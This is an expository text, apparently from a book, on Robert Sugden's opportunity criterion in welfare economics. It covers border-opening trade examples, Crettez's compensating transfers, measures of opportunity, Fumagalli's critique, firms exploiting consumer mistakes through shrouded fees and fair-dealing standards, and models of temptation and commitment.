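Ann and Finn have lost options, although nobody has taken anything from them or stopped them from trading. Their losses are pecuniary externalities, effects that other people's trades have on someone through prices. Guala (2020), in *Behavioural Politics*, notes that economists don't usually think these effects need fixing, unlike pollution. But an economist who judges arrangements by people's opportunities can hardly ignore them.

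Bob can now sell his apples for twice as much, but his two coins, which would once have bought him a seventh apple, now buy only half of one. His old and new opportunity sets are non-nested, meaning that each contains an option that the other lacks. The Individual Opportunity Criterion doesn't rank such sets.

A familiar argument for markets is that nobody can end up worse off than if she had kept what she started with. Chambers and Hayashi point out that this guarantee holds in general only when people start with no trade. Ann and Finn were already trading, so the guarantee doesn't protect them from a price change.

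### Sugden's extension of the criterion

In the extension he sketched in 2021, Sugden considers all the trades that the members of each group could carry out with their own endowments. The group's interactive opportunity set contains the trades that the regime allows and those that are dominated for at least one member. Interactive opportunity increases when these sets expand.

While the border is closed, Bob can't sell Eve an apple for four coins. That trade isn't dominated for either of them, because Bob gets only two coins for an apple in the valley and Eve pays six on the coast. It is therefore missing from their interactive opportunity set. Once the border opens, they can make the trade. Bob still can't sell Eve an apple for five coins, but that trade is now dominated for Eve, who can buy one for four.

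By the market theorem, every group's set is as large as it can be in a competitive market, so opening the border enlarges some groups' sets and shrinks none. Sugden concludes that interactive opportunity increases whenever two competitive economies with different relative prices merge, even if some individuals' opportunity sets shrink.

The extension also ranks some regimes that fail the criterion. If a country replaces a ban on all trade with a ban on trading only chewing gum, interactive opportunity increases. But a ban on trading apples and a ban on trading bread each block trades that the other permits, so the extension doesn't rank them.

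It also has little to offer Ann. She used to buy three apples from Bob for six coins, and now she can't. Yet the trade remains in their interactive opportunity set because it is dominated for Bob, who can sell three apples for twelve coins. The measure records no loss when one person can no longer make a trade because the other has a better offer. A defender could say that Ann got cheap apples only because the law stopped Bob from dealing with Eve. That may be a good reason to open the border, but it doesn't make the reform good for Ann, and Sugden wants to recommend arrangements to each person separately.

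### Letting people keep what they chose

Crettez proposes a rule that gives Ann more protection. A reform is admissible if everyone can still choose what they chose before it and the new regime satisfies the strong criterion. He argues that people should take responsibility for what they could have chosen before the reform but didn't, so the reform need not preserve those options.

Simply opening the border breaks this rule, because Ann can't get three apples for six coins when each costs four. Crettez therefore adds taxes and payments within each region. If q is the amount of good g that person i acquired before the reform, and the price of the good changes from p⁰ to p, she receives

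Tᵢ = Σ (p_g − p⁰_g) × q_{i,g}

where a negative number is a tax. Ann bought three apples and the price rose by two coins, so she receives six. Bob sold three, so he pays six. On the coast, where the price fell by two coins, Eve pays four and Finn receives four. The transfers add up to zero in each region because every apple that one person bought, somebody else sold.

Suppose the price is still four coins after these transfers. Ann has 16 coins, and if she spends 12 on three apples she will have four left, as before. She also gains some new options. If she buys only two apples she will have eight coins left, when previously she would have had six. But she can now afford only four apples, when previously she could have bought five.

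Crettez's rule does not count that loss because Ann could have bought five apples and chose not to. This fits badly with Sugden's wish to keep Coke available even though he never chooses it. A reform that made Coke too expensive for him but left him able to buy his usual coffee could satisfy the rule.

If Ann's preferences are coherent, she can satisfy them at least as well as before, since she can repeat her old choice. If she wants three apples in one mood and five in another, the rule protects only what she happened to choose before the reform. The transfers also depend on those choices, so if Bob expects the reform, he has a reason to sell fewer apples until it is over. Because Bob can no longer keep his six apples and two coins, the new regime passes the strong criterion only if we measure endowments after the transfers.

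Crettez's rule is still the most practical of these proposals, since it specifies who should receive money and how much. But it does so by giving special weight to people's past choices, which Sugden had hoped to avoid.

### Why counting options fails

Another approach is to measure how much opportunity each set of options contains, so that we can compare any two. Van Emmerick and Dold use Sugden's example of an airline that offers passengers water, orange juice, coffee or nothing. If a rival offers beer instead of coffee, neither set contains the other, but we could say they offer the same amount of opportunity because each has four options.

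In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three simple assumptions, or axioms, force us to rank sets in exactly this way:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom of choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

To see why, we can start with a menu that has only coffee and another that has only tea. By the first axiom, they offer equal freedom. If we add beer to both, the third axiom makes "coffee or beer" equal to "tea or beer". By swapping one option at a time like this, we can show that all pairs offer equal freedom. The second axiom says that "coffee or beer" offers more freedom than coffee alone. If we add tea to both, the third axiom implies that all three drinks offer more freedom than "coffee or tea". The same steps work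 for larger menus, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves saw that this was hard to accept. Suppose one commuter can travel only by blue car and another only by train. By the first axiom, they have equal freedom. If we also give each a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free. But a choice between two cars that differ only in colour seems to offer less freedom than a choice between a car and a train.

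In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, the philosopher Michael Garnett (2015) imagines a state that lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for their marriage licence but permits only heterosexual marriage. Its citizens have many options, but those options cover a very limited range.

The economist David Kreps had studied the value of flexibility in 1979. In his model, a person doesn't yet know what she will want, and she values a set by the best option it will give her in each possible case. If case s has probability π and gives option x a utility of U(x, s), then set A is worth

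V(A) = Σ π_s × max U(x, s)

where the maximum is over the options in A. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of clear weather, when a commuter values either car at 10 and the train at 4. In snow she values a car at 2 and the train at 8. The blue car alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Adding the red car leaves this at 8.4, while adding the train raises it to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6.

This explains well why the train adds more than a second car, but it depends on her preferences, so we have to list everything she might come to want and decide how much weight each possibility deserves. Her choices between sets can't fully settle the weights, because doubling the probability of snow has the same effect as doubling all her utilities in snow. Sugden's rule for ranking Joe's lottery options also considers every preference Joe might have, but it uses no weights, so it leaves many more pairs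 of sets unranked.

### Sugden's argument that opportunity cannot be measured

Sugden tried to develop a measure of opportunity in the 1990s, but by 2003 he had concluded that this was impossible. In *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, he argues that measuring opportunity requires dividing the world into options and judging how different they are. The division will be arbitrary unless it reflects some view of what people might normally or reasonably want to choose. A measure based on such a view will undervalue options that matter only to people with unusual aims.

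For example, most people would say that two copies of the same stamp with different perforations offer hardly any choice, but to a collector they may be as different as a car and a train. An economist can add a category for collectors once she knows about them, but she can't do this for interests that nobody has yet developed. This is a serious defect if, like Mill, we value opportunity partly because it lets people become original.

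The philosopher Ian Carter suggests measuring freedom by how much people can change the physical world. On this view, a shopper with 21 brands of washing powder is not three times as free as one with seven, because each extra brand lets her do little that she couldn't already do. Carter later conceded that his formula doesn't give this result and needs revision. Sugden objects that physical movement is only one way to describe change, and asks why we should prefer a physicist's description to a biologist's or an artist's.

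Garnett thinks Sugden asks for too much neutrality, because we value opportunity for particular reasons, such as the possibility that our current judgements are mistaken, and we can use those reasons to decide which measure is best. Garnett's proposal combines the value of particular liberties with the variety and number of a person's options. The weight of each component depends on how strong we think the reasons for neutrality are.

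Garnett seems right that a measure can be useful without anticipating every conceivable interest. Nearly everyone would agree that the state with the fancy marriage licences offers too little variety. But philosophers disagree about the weights, and Sugden's economist can use only judgements that each citizen accepts. So Sugden's argument casts doubt on using a single scale to settle disputed comparisons, though it doesn't rule out rough comparisons that people agree on.

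For questions of distribution, Sugden's *Opportunity as mutual advantage* proposes the more practical measure of real income, which is income adjusted for prices, provided that markets already give people the opportunity to trade for mutual benefit. Ann's 10 coins bought five apples before the border opened and buy two and a half afterwards, so her real income in apples has halved. With many goods, we must also decide how much weight to give each price, and statisticians usually base the weights on what people buy. The payment of six coins that Crettez's formula gives Ann is just enough for her to buy her old basket at the new price. Real income is a workable measure, but in practice it relies on people's choices, which may be incoherent.

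### Whether preferences are any easier to use

*Preferences versus opportunities* (online 2022, print 2024) contains the most systematic case against replacing preferences with opportunities. Fumagalli admits that preference-based approaches face serious difficulties but argues that opportunity-based approaches are no more reliable or informative.

Fumagalli begins with the problem of measurement. Policymakers often need to know which of two policies offers more opportunity, but Sugden's theory can't rank them when neither opportunity set contains the other. Fumagalli says that the same problem affects interactive opportunity. This is mostly right, although Sugden's 2021 extension does rank some regimes that the original criterion couldn't. Fumagalli also anticipates the suggestion to use real income, and replies that actual markets are often not competitive enough, which is a good answer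 to anyone who thinks real income solves the whole problem. But economists who follow Bernheim and Rangel also leave options unranked when people's choices conflict, so it isn't clear that using preferences would let policymakers rank many more policies in the cases that prompted Sugden's theory.

Fumagalli also doubts that opportunities are valuable in themselves. Many people who know that their preferences are unstable don't value the freedom to act on all of them, and extra options can make a choice more tiring or feed an addiction. Sugden's pension example partly answers this objection, because people can want opportunity as a means to whatever else they value. But if some people don't want opportunity, Fumagalli is right that Sugden has given them no reason to accept his standard.

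Extra options can also do harm when several people choose at once. Imagine two fishermen who share a lake, each with a small net that brings in three fish a day. Then both get the option of using a large net. If only one uses it, he catches four fish a day and the other catches none. If both use it, they damage the stock and catch only one fish each. Each does better with the large net whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with two fewer fish a day than before. Fumagalli cites cases with this structure, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

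Sugden accepts that his argument for larger individual opportunity sets may not apply to interactive choice, and says his book never claimed it did. Both fishermen would gain from agreeing to use only small nets, and a contractarian can recommend that agreement. But his concession means "more opportunity is better" is advice for a person considering her own options, and a government can't safely use it as a rule for everyone at once.

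Fumagalli's objection about self-constraint is stronger than these points about value. It gives economists a reason to ask people which restrictions they want, but it doesn't show that economists can discover what people would prefer if they were better informed.

Fumagalli's remaining challenge to Sugden's contractarian standpoint is that hardly any policy will qualify if it has to benefit every person. On a preference-based approach, a government can adopt a policy that most people prefer if it doesn't seriously harm the others. Sugden could reply that he is recommending a whole system to each citizen. Ann may lose from one reform and still expect to gain from living in an economy where people are free to trade. This reply makes the condition easier to meet, but an economist who relies on it can't use the condition to choose between individual reforms.

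On balance, Fumagalli shows that opportunity can't completely replace preferences in policy analysis. His defense of purified preferences is less successful, because the difficulty of measuring opportunity doesn't make it easier to say what Joe really wants at the cafeteria counter.

### Why markets cannot be fair

Ann might complain that losing her cheap apples is unfair when she has done nothing wrong. Sugden agrees that she may not deserve the loss, but argues that no market economy could protect everyone from such losses.

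Sugden (2022), in *Relational equality, mutual benefit and social insurance*, directs this argument against luck egalitarians, who believe that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Luck and choice are hard to separate in a market. Finn chose to grow apples, but the opportunities that career would bring depended on what thousands of strangers would later choose to buy and sell, so nobody could have told him in advance what those opportunities would be.

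Sugden also imagines shipwreck survivors who have equal resources but different beliefs about how to produce food on their island. They can find out who is right only by trying. Those whose beliefs prove true will do better, although they may have worked no harder than the others. If the group took away all such gains, its members would have less reason to find out what works. In his earlier *Living with unfairness* (2004), Sugden concluded that markets are compatible with giving everyone an equal start, judged by what people know at the time, but not with equal rewards for equal effort.

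This is a strong argument against full compensation, but not against the partial social insurance that Sugden supports. He describes a poor island of farmers, fishermen and craftsmen that is deciding whether to trade with a large, rich country. Trade would raise the islanders' total income, but some craftsmen would lose their customers. To make trade acceptable to everyone, he recommends a tax-financed scheme that guarantees every islander the opportunity to receive some share of the gains.

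Contributions would be compulsory, and nobody would lose her right to help because she had made bad decisions. Recipients might, however, have to accept suitable work if it was available. Sugden, like Rawls, opposes paying a basic income to people who prefer to surf all day. The winners have a reason to contribute because they need the losers to keep supporting the market, and because their own talents would be worth far less without it. This reasoning also explains why the insurance is national when trade is not. A London lawyer may do more business with a waiter in Thailand than with a restaurant worker in Middlesbrough, but the restaurant worker's vote, unlike the waiter's, affects whether Britain keeps its market economy.

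Fumagalli objects that Sugden measures everyone's gains relative to what they have now. If Bob's grandfather stole the orchard from Dan's grandfather, Dan can claim a share of the benefits of future trade under this approach, but not the orchard. Dan may therefore have good reason to reject a bargain that Sugden would recommend to him.

It is also unclear how large the losers' share should be. Guala imagines Jack, who has spent most of his life earning about €20,000 a year in a car factory when the company moves production to Romania. A small unemployment benefit is better than no income, so Jack gains from social insurance if we measure from the day after he loses his job. But Jack will probably compare the benefit with his old salary and feel cheated. Sugden wants institutions that people with ordinary psychology will support, so he can't dismiss this reaction as a mistake. Experiments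 he cites also suggest that many people are more willing to even out inequalities caused by luck than those caused by choice.

Guala expects the outcome to depend partly on bargaining power and probably to involve much more redistribution than mutual benefit alone would justify. The payment a loser needs will also depend on her age. A craftsman of 25 might accept a small payment because she can retrain and share in decades of growth. Someone of 63 who loses the same customers may not live to see much of that growth, so she would have little reason to agree to the reform unless the payment covered most of her loss.

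## Firms that profit from consumers' mistakes

Ann lost out when the border opened and apples became more expensive, but nobody was trying to make money from her. Some firms, however, deliberately profit from customers who change their minds or overlook part of a price. An economist who judges markets by preference satisfaction can say that these customers are making mistakes and that the firms are exploiting them. Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't depend on which choices are mistakes, so it may seem to give no grounds for objecting to what these firms do.

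### Traders competing for an inconsistent customer

Sugden's 2004 article addresses this worry, because its rational traders try to profit from consumers who aren't rational. A small example shows why competition among the traders matters.

Nell owns an apple. In the morning she doesn't much want it and will sell it for £1. By the afternoon she would pay £3 for one. If she can deal with only one trader, he buys her apple for £1, sells it back to her for £3 and keeps the difference. Nell ends up with the same apple and £2 less, much like Tom, who kept paying to swap his fruit.

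Then a second trader opens a stall. He can take the business by offering Nell £1.20 in the morning, and the first trader can win it back by offering £1.40, or by charging only £2.80 in the afternoon. They will keep outbidding and undercutting each other until there is no profit left. If it costs nothing to keep an apple until the afternoon, that happens when they buy and sell at the same price, perhaps £2. Nell can then sell her apple, change her mind and buy it back without losing any money, or for a loss of 10p if storage costs 10p.

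Competition like this lets Sugden's economy satisfy the opportunity criterion in equilibrium, and it is why he regards money pumps as benign overall. According to *The responsibility criterion*, the working-paper version, this holds even if people's preferences remain incoherent, so consumers don't have to learn to be consistent.

Competition removes the traders' profit from Nell's inconsistency, but she still has to cover the cost of her trades. If each swap costs Tom's stallholder 1p, rivals will drive the 20p fee down to about 1p, and 50 swaps will cost Tom about 50p instead of £10, though he will still have spent the afternoon swapping in circles. If there is only one stall in town, he will probably go on paying 20p.

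Competition protects Nell because she notices when someone offers her a better price. Her preferences change, but she makes no mistake about the terms of any trade. Many firms make money from customers who make such mistakes.

### Cheap printers and expensive ink

Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* explains how firms can keep hiding a charge even when they compete hard and could advertise for free.

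Suppose a printer costs £100 to make and its ink costs nothing to supply. Every firm sells the printer for £80 and charges £40 for the ink. Half the buyers don't think about ink when they choose a printer. The other half know about the charge and avoid it by printing less at home, which is as bad for them as losing £10.

| | Pays the firm | Inconvenience | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who overlooks the ink | £120 | £0 | £120 |
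| Careful buyer | £80 | £10 | £90 |
| Buyer from an honest rival | £100 | £0 | £100 |

On average, a firm receives 80 + ½ × 40 = £100 per customer, so it breaks even. It loses £20 on each careful buyer and makes £20 on each of the other customers. It can't get rid of the careful buyers, because any price high enough to put them off would put off the profitable customers too.

Now an honest rival offers a printer for £100 with free ink. Buyers who overlook the price of ink compare £100 with £80, careful buyers compare £100 with £90, and both groups choose the £80 printer. The rival could run an advertisement warning everyone about the price of ink, but a buyer who understands the warning becomes a careful buyer, and her best deal is still the £80 printer. The advertisement saves her £30, costs the other firm £40 and earns the rival nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

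The curse depends on how many people overlook the charge. If a share α of buyers overlook a charge of p, competition lowers the price of the printer by αp. Careful buyers prefer the cheap printer as long as this saving is greater than e, the cost of avoiding the charge:

αp > e

Here the saving is £20 and the inconvenience is £10. If only 20 per cent of buyers overlooked the ink, the printer would cost £92, or £102 for careful buyers including the inconvenience, so the honest rival could win them over. With these numbers, competition exposes the hidden charge only if fewer than a quarter of buyers overlook it.

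Competition has eliminated the firms' profit, as it did with Nell's traders, but the firms still overcharge for ink. Compared with honest pricing, buyers who overlook the ink lose £20 and careful buyers gain £10. The average loss is £5 per customer, because the careful half each put up with £10 of inconvenience to avoid using ink that costs nothing to supply.

The numbers in the example above are invented, but Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. By their calculation, printing ten pages a day at 10 cents each costs $1,460 over four years, for a printer that might have cost $50. Customers learn, and people who have been with a bank longer pay fewer of its fees. But new customers keep arriving, and Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to keep inventing new charges.

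### What the opportunity criterion misses

Part of this arrangement can fail the strong criterion. Suppose another company could make a compatible cartridge for almost nothing and would sell it for £5. If the printer maker blocks this rival, the market fails the criterion, because the rival and a printer owner can't make a trade that both might want, and neither has a better alternative. Gabaix and Laibson report that printer makers did block such rivals, by building a patented print head into each cartridge. They are wary of forcing firms to open these markets, because that might discourage invention.

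But this objection is about the lack of competition in ink, and it would apply even if every buyer knew the price. Suppose that instead of charging for ink, the firm charges £40 for late payment and mentions this only in the small print. No rival can sell the customer a way to avoid that fee. She was free to pay on time, and if that would have cost her nothing, paying late is a dominated option, since it leaves her with the same printer and £40 less. Sugden's market theorem assumes that people want more money, so it doesn't cover a customer who pays £40 for nothing because she forgot a date.

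Someone might answer that an option a customer can't find isn't really open to her. This is plausible if a firm never mentions its low tariff, but less clear if the firm mentions it on page nine. To decide, an economist has to judge how much attention we can expect of customers, which can't be read off a list of their options.

### Fair dealing between a firm and its customer

Sugden later addressed this problem with Lyons in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*. The paper proposes a standard for how firms should treat their customers, to be used alongside the usual standards of efficiency and equality. Under this standard, a firm must not deceive customers or hinder them from leaving or dealing with another seller. It also must not take advantage of anyone whose ability to understand the deal or search for a better one is visibly impaired.

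Whether a firm is deceiving its customers depends on what they can reasonably expect in that kind of market. Shoppers at a flea market expect less help from the seller than shoppers in a department store do. Most people who buy a printer expect to buy ink for it, so a firm that hides the price of its cartridges is deceiving them. Lyons and Sugden count drawing attention away from relevant information as hiding it, so the firm may be deceiving customers even if it has published the price somewhere.

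Relying on normal expectations seems to leave a loophole. If 60 per cent of buyers came to expect expensive ink, the firm could say that it was only doing what most customers expected. Hiding the price would still be profitable, because 40 per cent of buyers would not expect it and the firm needs only a quarter. Lyons and Sugden close the loophole by requiring a firm to publicise an obviously relevant practice if it knows that some groups of customers are likely to expect something else. They also want firms to be able to explain their pricing in public, which would be awkward for a printer maker that can charge £80 because half its customers forget about the ink.

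Insurance raises a similar problem. In a survey for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, people considered Mr Smith, who has been with an insurer for five years and pays £500, and Mr Jones, who owns an identical house and gets a quote from the same insurer for £300. Only 9 per cent thought this was fair, although 89 per cent knew that new customers typically pay less, and 80 per cent thought it fair that someone who shopped around at renewal should save £75. Lyons and Sugden argue that the insurer treats Mr Smith unfairly by hiding a price he could have had. They would still allow cheap introductory offers only for new customers, if the purpose is to let them try the product or to compensate them for the trouble of switching.

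Lyons and Sugden also think personalised prices can be fair if the firm discloses the practice. A house insurer asks about the age of the roof, so customers expect the quote to reflect their risk. If the insurer also charges more to people who seem unlikely to check the price next year, and doesn't tell them, it is deceiving them. If it announces that it sets prices individually for profit, it breaks no rule of fair dealing, even though its customers will find it harder to compare offers, a problem Lyons and Sugden leave to competition policy. Even with the announcement, the insurer couldn't fairly charge a customer more because it inferred from her data that she probably has dementia. Lyons and Sugden count statistical inference as a way of observing that a customer is vulnerable.

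Hindrance covers contracts that are easy to enter and hard to leave. Lyons and Sugden take a useful test from another British regulator. A contract passes if the customer can cancel as easily as she signed up. A gym's contract fails if people can join online but have to cancel by post or by calling a phone line that nobody answers. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and made it hard for them to cancel. If those claims were correct, Amazon had broken both of the main conditions, and the commission could object without deciding whether Prime was good for its members.

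Firms can also hinder customers by doing nothing. Few people remember when a contract renews, so Lyons and Sugden think a firm should remind customers early enough to look elsewhere. They also object to offers that expire before buyers have time to compare them with others.

### What regulators can require

Sugden has argued that regulators may make important contract terms prominent because most customers will admit that they skip the small print. The fairness standard supports the same policy whether or not customers admit this. A firm that buries an important clause doesn't give its customer a proper chance to judge whether the deal benefits her. Some British rules already work this way. Insurers must print last year's price next to the new quote, and the energy regulator has told suppliers to inform customers each year of any cheaper tariff they offer.

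Disclosure is easier to require for some products than for others. A regulator could make printer manufacturers display the cost of ink per page, but no single number sums up the fees on a bank account. Gabaix and Laibson note that disclosure laws for credit cards and mortgages have had mixed success. Some governments cap hidden charges instead. Singapore, for example, limited how much hotels could add to the cost of an international phone call. Lyons and Sugden's standard doesn't support such a cap when the price is clear, because it doesn't cover how the buyer and seller divide the gains from a trade.

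The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on several million users of the ticket site StubHub. Some saw the full price from the start, and others saw the mandatory fees, typically about 15 per cent, only later in the purchase. Users who didn't see the fees at first spent about 21 per cent more and were 14 per cent more likely to buy. They also bought better tickets. Showing fees upfront reduced StubHub's revenue, and at least 28 per cent of the loss came from users choosing lower-quality tickets. The effect lasted beyond a user's first purchase and extended to experienced users, so ignorance of the fees can't explain all of it.

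Everyone in the experiment could see the full price before paying, so an economist who wants to call the extra spending a mistake has to decide which display revealed people's true preferences. Perhaps people overspent because the fees appeared when they were already looking forward to the concert, or perhaps the high opening price made them too cautious. Lyons and Sugden don't need to settle this, because a mandatory fee is obviously relevant to the deal, and Blake and colleagues found from users' clicks that hiding it at first made prices harder to compare.

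The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and tactics such as countdown timers, according to Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including mandatory fees, whenever they advertise a price. Sellers can still set their fees as high as they like, but they must state prices in a form that buyers can compare.

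### Prices that shoppers can compare

A firm can weaken competition without hiding anything by quoting its prices in an unusual way that makes them hard to compare. For example, one shop might sell water in half-litre bottles, another in 70-centilitre bottles, and a third at three bottles for the price of two. Gaudeul and Sugden (2007), in *Spurious Complexity and Common Standards in Markets for Consumer Goods*, suggest that shoppers might correct this themselves by favouring firms that quote prices in the same way.

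Suppose three shops charge between £1 and £2 a litre, with every price in that range equally likely. Two of them use the same size of bottle. A shopper who is bad at division can reliably compare those two and ignore the third. If she buys the cheaper of the two, she will pay £1.33 a litre on average. She would pay £1.25 if she could compare all three, and £1.50 if she chose at random. If enough people shop like this, the third shop will lose customers until it adopts the common size.

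Sugden and Zheng, in *Do consumers take advantage of common pricing standards?*, tested the idea on 171 people, most of them students. In each round, participants had to search for the cheapest of 24 offers without a calculator, and they earned more for finding a lower price. A typical offer read "10.60 points × 95%". When all 24 offers used the same percentage or the same more complicated formula, participants only had to compare the original prices. When the formulas differed, they had to do the arithmetic.

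| Offers with the same formula | Participants who found the cheapest offer |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 82–86% |
| 8 of the 24 | 19–37% |
| None | 21–28% |

A shared formula helped a great deal when every offer used it, but hardly at all when only a third did. In that case, participants were more likely to look at the offers that shared a formula but less likely to choose them. Across three formulas of varying difficulty, these offers received only 17 to 29 per cent of the choices.

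Sugden and Zheng trace this to a sensible-looking habit. Participants picked the cheapest of the eight similar offers, then compared it with the other sixteen as if it were just one more offer. They gave too little weight to the fact that it had already beaten seven others, so they sometimes rejected it for a worse offer after getting the arithmetic wrong. They would have done better, and saved time, by ignoring the sixteen awkward offers. In a market full of such shoppers, a firm would gain customers by keeping its odd-sized bottle.

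In a more encouraging experiment, reported in *Do Consumers Prefer Offers That Are Easy to Compare?*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2011) found that enough participants favoured comparable offers to deter firms from adding needless complexity. Sugden and Zheng point out that these participants had a time limit and were judging areas of paint instead of doing sums. People may be readier to ignore an awkward offer when they are in a hurry, or when doing so doesn't mean admitting to being bad at arithmetic.

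The experiments suggest that relying on shoppers to bring about common standards is risky, and that a standard will help most if a regulator applies it to every firm. This fits well with Sugden's approach, because requiring all shops to display a price per litre doesn't stop anyone from buying or selling any amount of water. But a badly drawn standard could reduce people's options. If airlines had to include a suitcase in every fare, passengers without one could no longer pay less. Sugden and Zheng accept separate charges for things that customers can really do without.

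### Whether the wrong lies in the harm

Sunstein holds that welfare matters most, and on that view a hidden charge is wrong simply because it leaves the customer worse off. Thaler similarly contrasts nudging people for their own good with marketing to them for profit, and wants firms to clean up what he calls "sludge". The economist Adam Oliver proposes regulating firms that use psychological cues to sell people more than they would otherwise want. He treats the extra purchases as a harm the firm imposes on its customers.

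Lyons and Sugden reply with the case of Arthur and Bella, who use the same bank. Arthur is an 85-year-old with a good pension and a failing memory, and he keeps incurring high charges. Bella is a 30-year-old single mother with a low income who watches her account carefully. Competition passes on the money from Arthur's charges to customers like her. A pound is probably worth more to Bella than to Arthur, so an economist who adds up welfare might approve of the result. But most of us would think the bank had treated Arthur unfairly.

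This is a good argument against judging the bank by total welfare, but a critic can still say that the bank wronged Arthur by harming him, however much Bella gained. Harm seems to be at least part of the explanation, since nobody would complain if a printer maker concealed that its ink was free. Lyons and Sugden also assume that customers would rather pay less for the same thing, so their standard includes a small judgement about what is good for people. But the opportunity criterion already includes that judgement, and it requires no theory of anyone's true preferences.

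A standard based on harm is even harder to apply when the customer's preferences are in doubt. Car dealers in Britain sell guaranteed asset protection insurance. Buyers can typically get equivalent cover elsewhere for much less, yet over 90 per cent of sales are add-ons to the purchase of a car. Perhaps the excitement of the showroom makes people buy insurance they don't want, or perhaps people want it but never get round to buying it at home. Oliver needs to know how much insurance they would "otherwise" want, but they behave differently in the showroom and at home. A regulator who follows Lyons and Sugden can at least require the dealer to give customers time to compare prices.

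The critics have a stronger case against charges that people overlook even when firms are open about them. Suppose the law makes printer manufacturers put the price of ink on the front of the box, and the share of buyers who overlook it falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Competition then raises the price of the printer to £88. Careful buyers bear a total cost of £98, so the honest rival at £100 still attracts no buyers. Buyers who miss the label now pay £128 instead of £120, because there are fewer of them to cover everyone else's discount. The firms are no longer deceiving anyone, and they meet Lyons and Sugden's standard unless those buyers are visibly vulnerable. A regulator who cares about what people end up paying would have a reason to cap the price of ink. Lyons and Sugden don't rule out paternalistic measures, but they would prefer a democratic mandate for them to the discretion of an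 independent regulator.

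## Temptation, commitment and the case for fewer options

Clearer prices would help a customer who overlooks the cost of ink when she buys a printer, but they won't help a smoker who is trying to quit. The smoker already knows what cigarettes cost and what they do to her, and she may still wish that the shop would refuse to sell her any. If her wish is reasonable, then having more options isn't always in a person's interest, contrary to what Sugden's Individual Opportunity Criterion implies.

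### Taking today what you refused yesterday

Economists usually model temptation as a problem of timing. Suppose a treat gives Ruth 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and 10 units of discomfort the next day, when she feels ill, and that she gives everything after the present day half weight. When the treat is in front of her, it is worth 6 − ½ × 10 = 1, so she eats it. The day before, both the pleasure and the illness were in the future, so the treat was worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2, and she would have refused it.

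In general, such a person values a series of daily results u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …)

where β is less than 1. Her choices are time-inconsistent because she ranks the same two outcomes differently on different days. Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If Ruth valued each day at 10 per cent less than the day before it, looking at the treat from a day earlier would shrink the pleasure and the illness in the same proportion, and she would make the same decision on both days.

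Judged from the day before, being free to eat the treat leaves Ruth 2 worse off than if nobody offered it. If she foresees this, she will give up anything worth less than 2 to have the option removed. She might use a commitment device, which restricts or penalises her own later choices. The Individual Opportunity Criterion instead ranks having the option above not having it, because "treat or no treat" includes everything in "no treat" plus one more thing she might want.

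Ruth may not foresee what she will do. If she expects to give the future 70 per cent weight, she predicts that the treat will be worth 6 − 7 = −1 and sees no need for a commitment device. If she expects to give it 55 per cent weight, she predicts that she will give in, and she might promise to pay a fine of 1 the next day if she does. She expects the fine to be just enough to stop her, since 6 − 0.55 × 11 = −0.05. But her actual weight is one half, and 6 − ½ × 11 = 0.5, so she eats the treat and pays the fine. Economists call such people partially naive, and a commitment device can leave them worse off than having none.

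Sugden's responsible person would accept both of Ruth's judgements as her own. Economists who call her choice a mistake side with her earlier judgement, which at least gives the pleasure and the illness equal weight. But the same numbers could also fit someone who thinks, once she is at the party, that a good evening is worth a bad morning. Her regret the next day doesn't show that she chose wrongly, because by then the pleasure is over and only the illness is left. Ruth can therefore coherently stand by her choice and also coherently ask, a day ahead, for someone to take the treat away, but the criterion gives no weight to that request.

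### Options that cost something even if nobody takes them

In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which an option can do harm even if the person never chooses it. A person first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. She values menu A at

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u measures how good an option is for her when nothing else tempts her, and v measures how tempting it is. The second term subtracts the pull of the most tempting thing on the menu, whether or not she takes it.

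Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, and a menu with only the burger is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If both are available, she chooses the salad, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2. But the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, because having to resist the burger lowers its value by 2. She eats the same lunch as she would from the salad-only menu, but is worse off. If the burger's temptation value, v, rises to 4, she chooses the burger, and the menu with both is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger-only menu.

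The salad example is harder for Sugden to answer than the first model. Ruth had two conflicting judgements about the treat, and he could decline to choose between them, but the diner never changes her mind about what to eat. Sugden argued that a larger set lets a person do what she wants at least as well as a smaller one. That is still true in the sense that she can have her salad, but it ignores the effort of choosing it. He could reply that by "interest" he means only wider opportunity, but she could then ask why she should want more of it.

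In Kreps's model of flexibility, by contrast, an extra option can never make a menu worse. Each model covers a motive that the other leaves out, and one person can have both. A diner might want fish on the menu in case she doesn't feel like salad, and also want the burger removed so that it doesn't tempt her.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who fit Gul and Pesendorfer's description. Participants did a tedious task for pay, with the temptation of giving up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three situations: having no access to the story, being able to choose whether to read it, and getting it for certain. A random rule then determined which situation each person got, so some who had asked not to have the choice faced that choice anyway.

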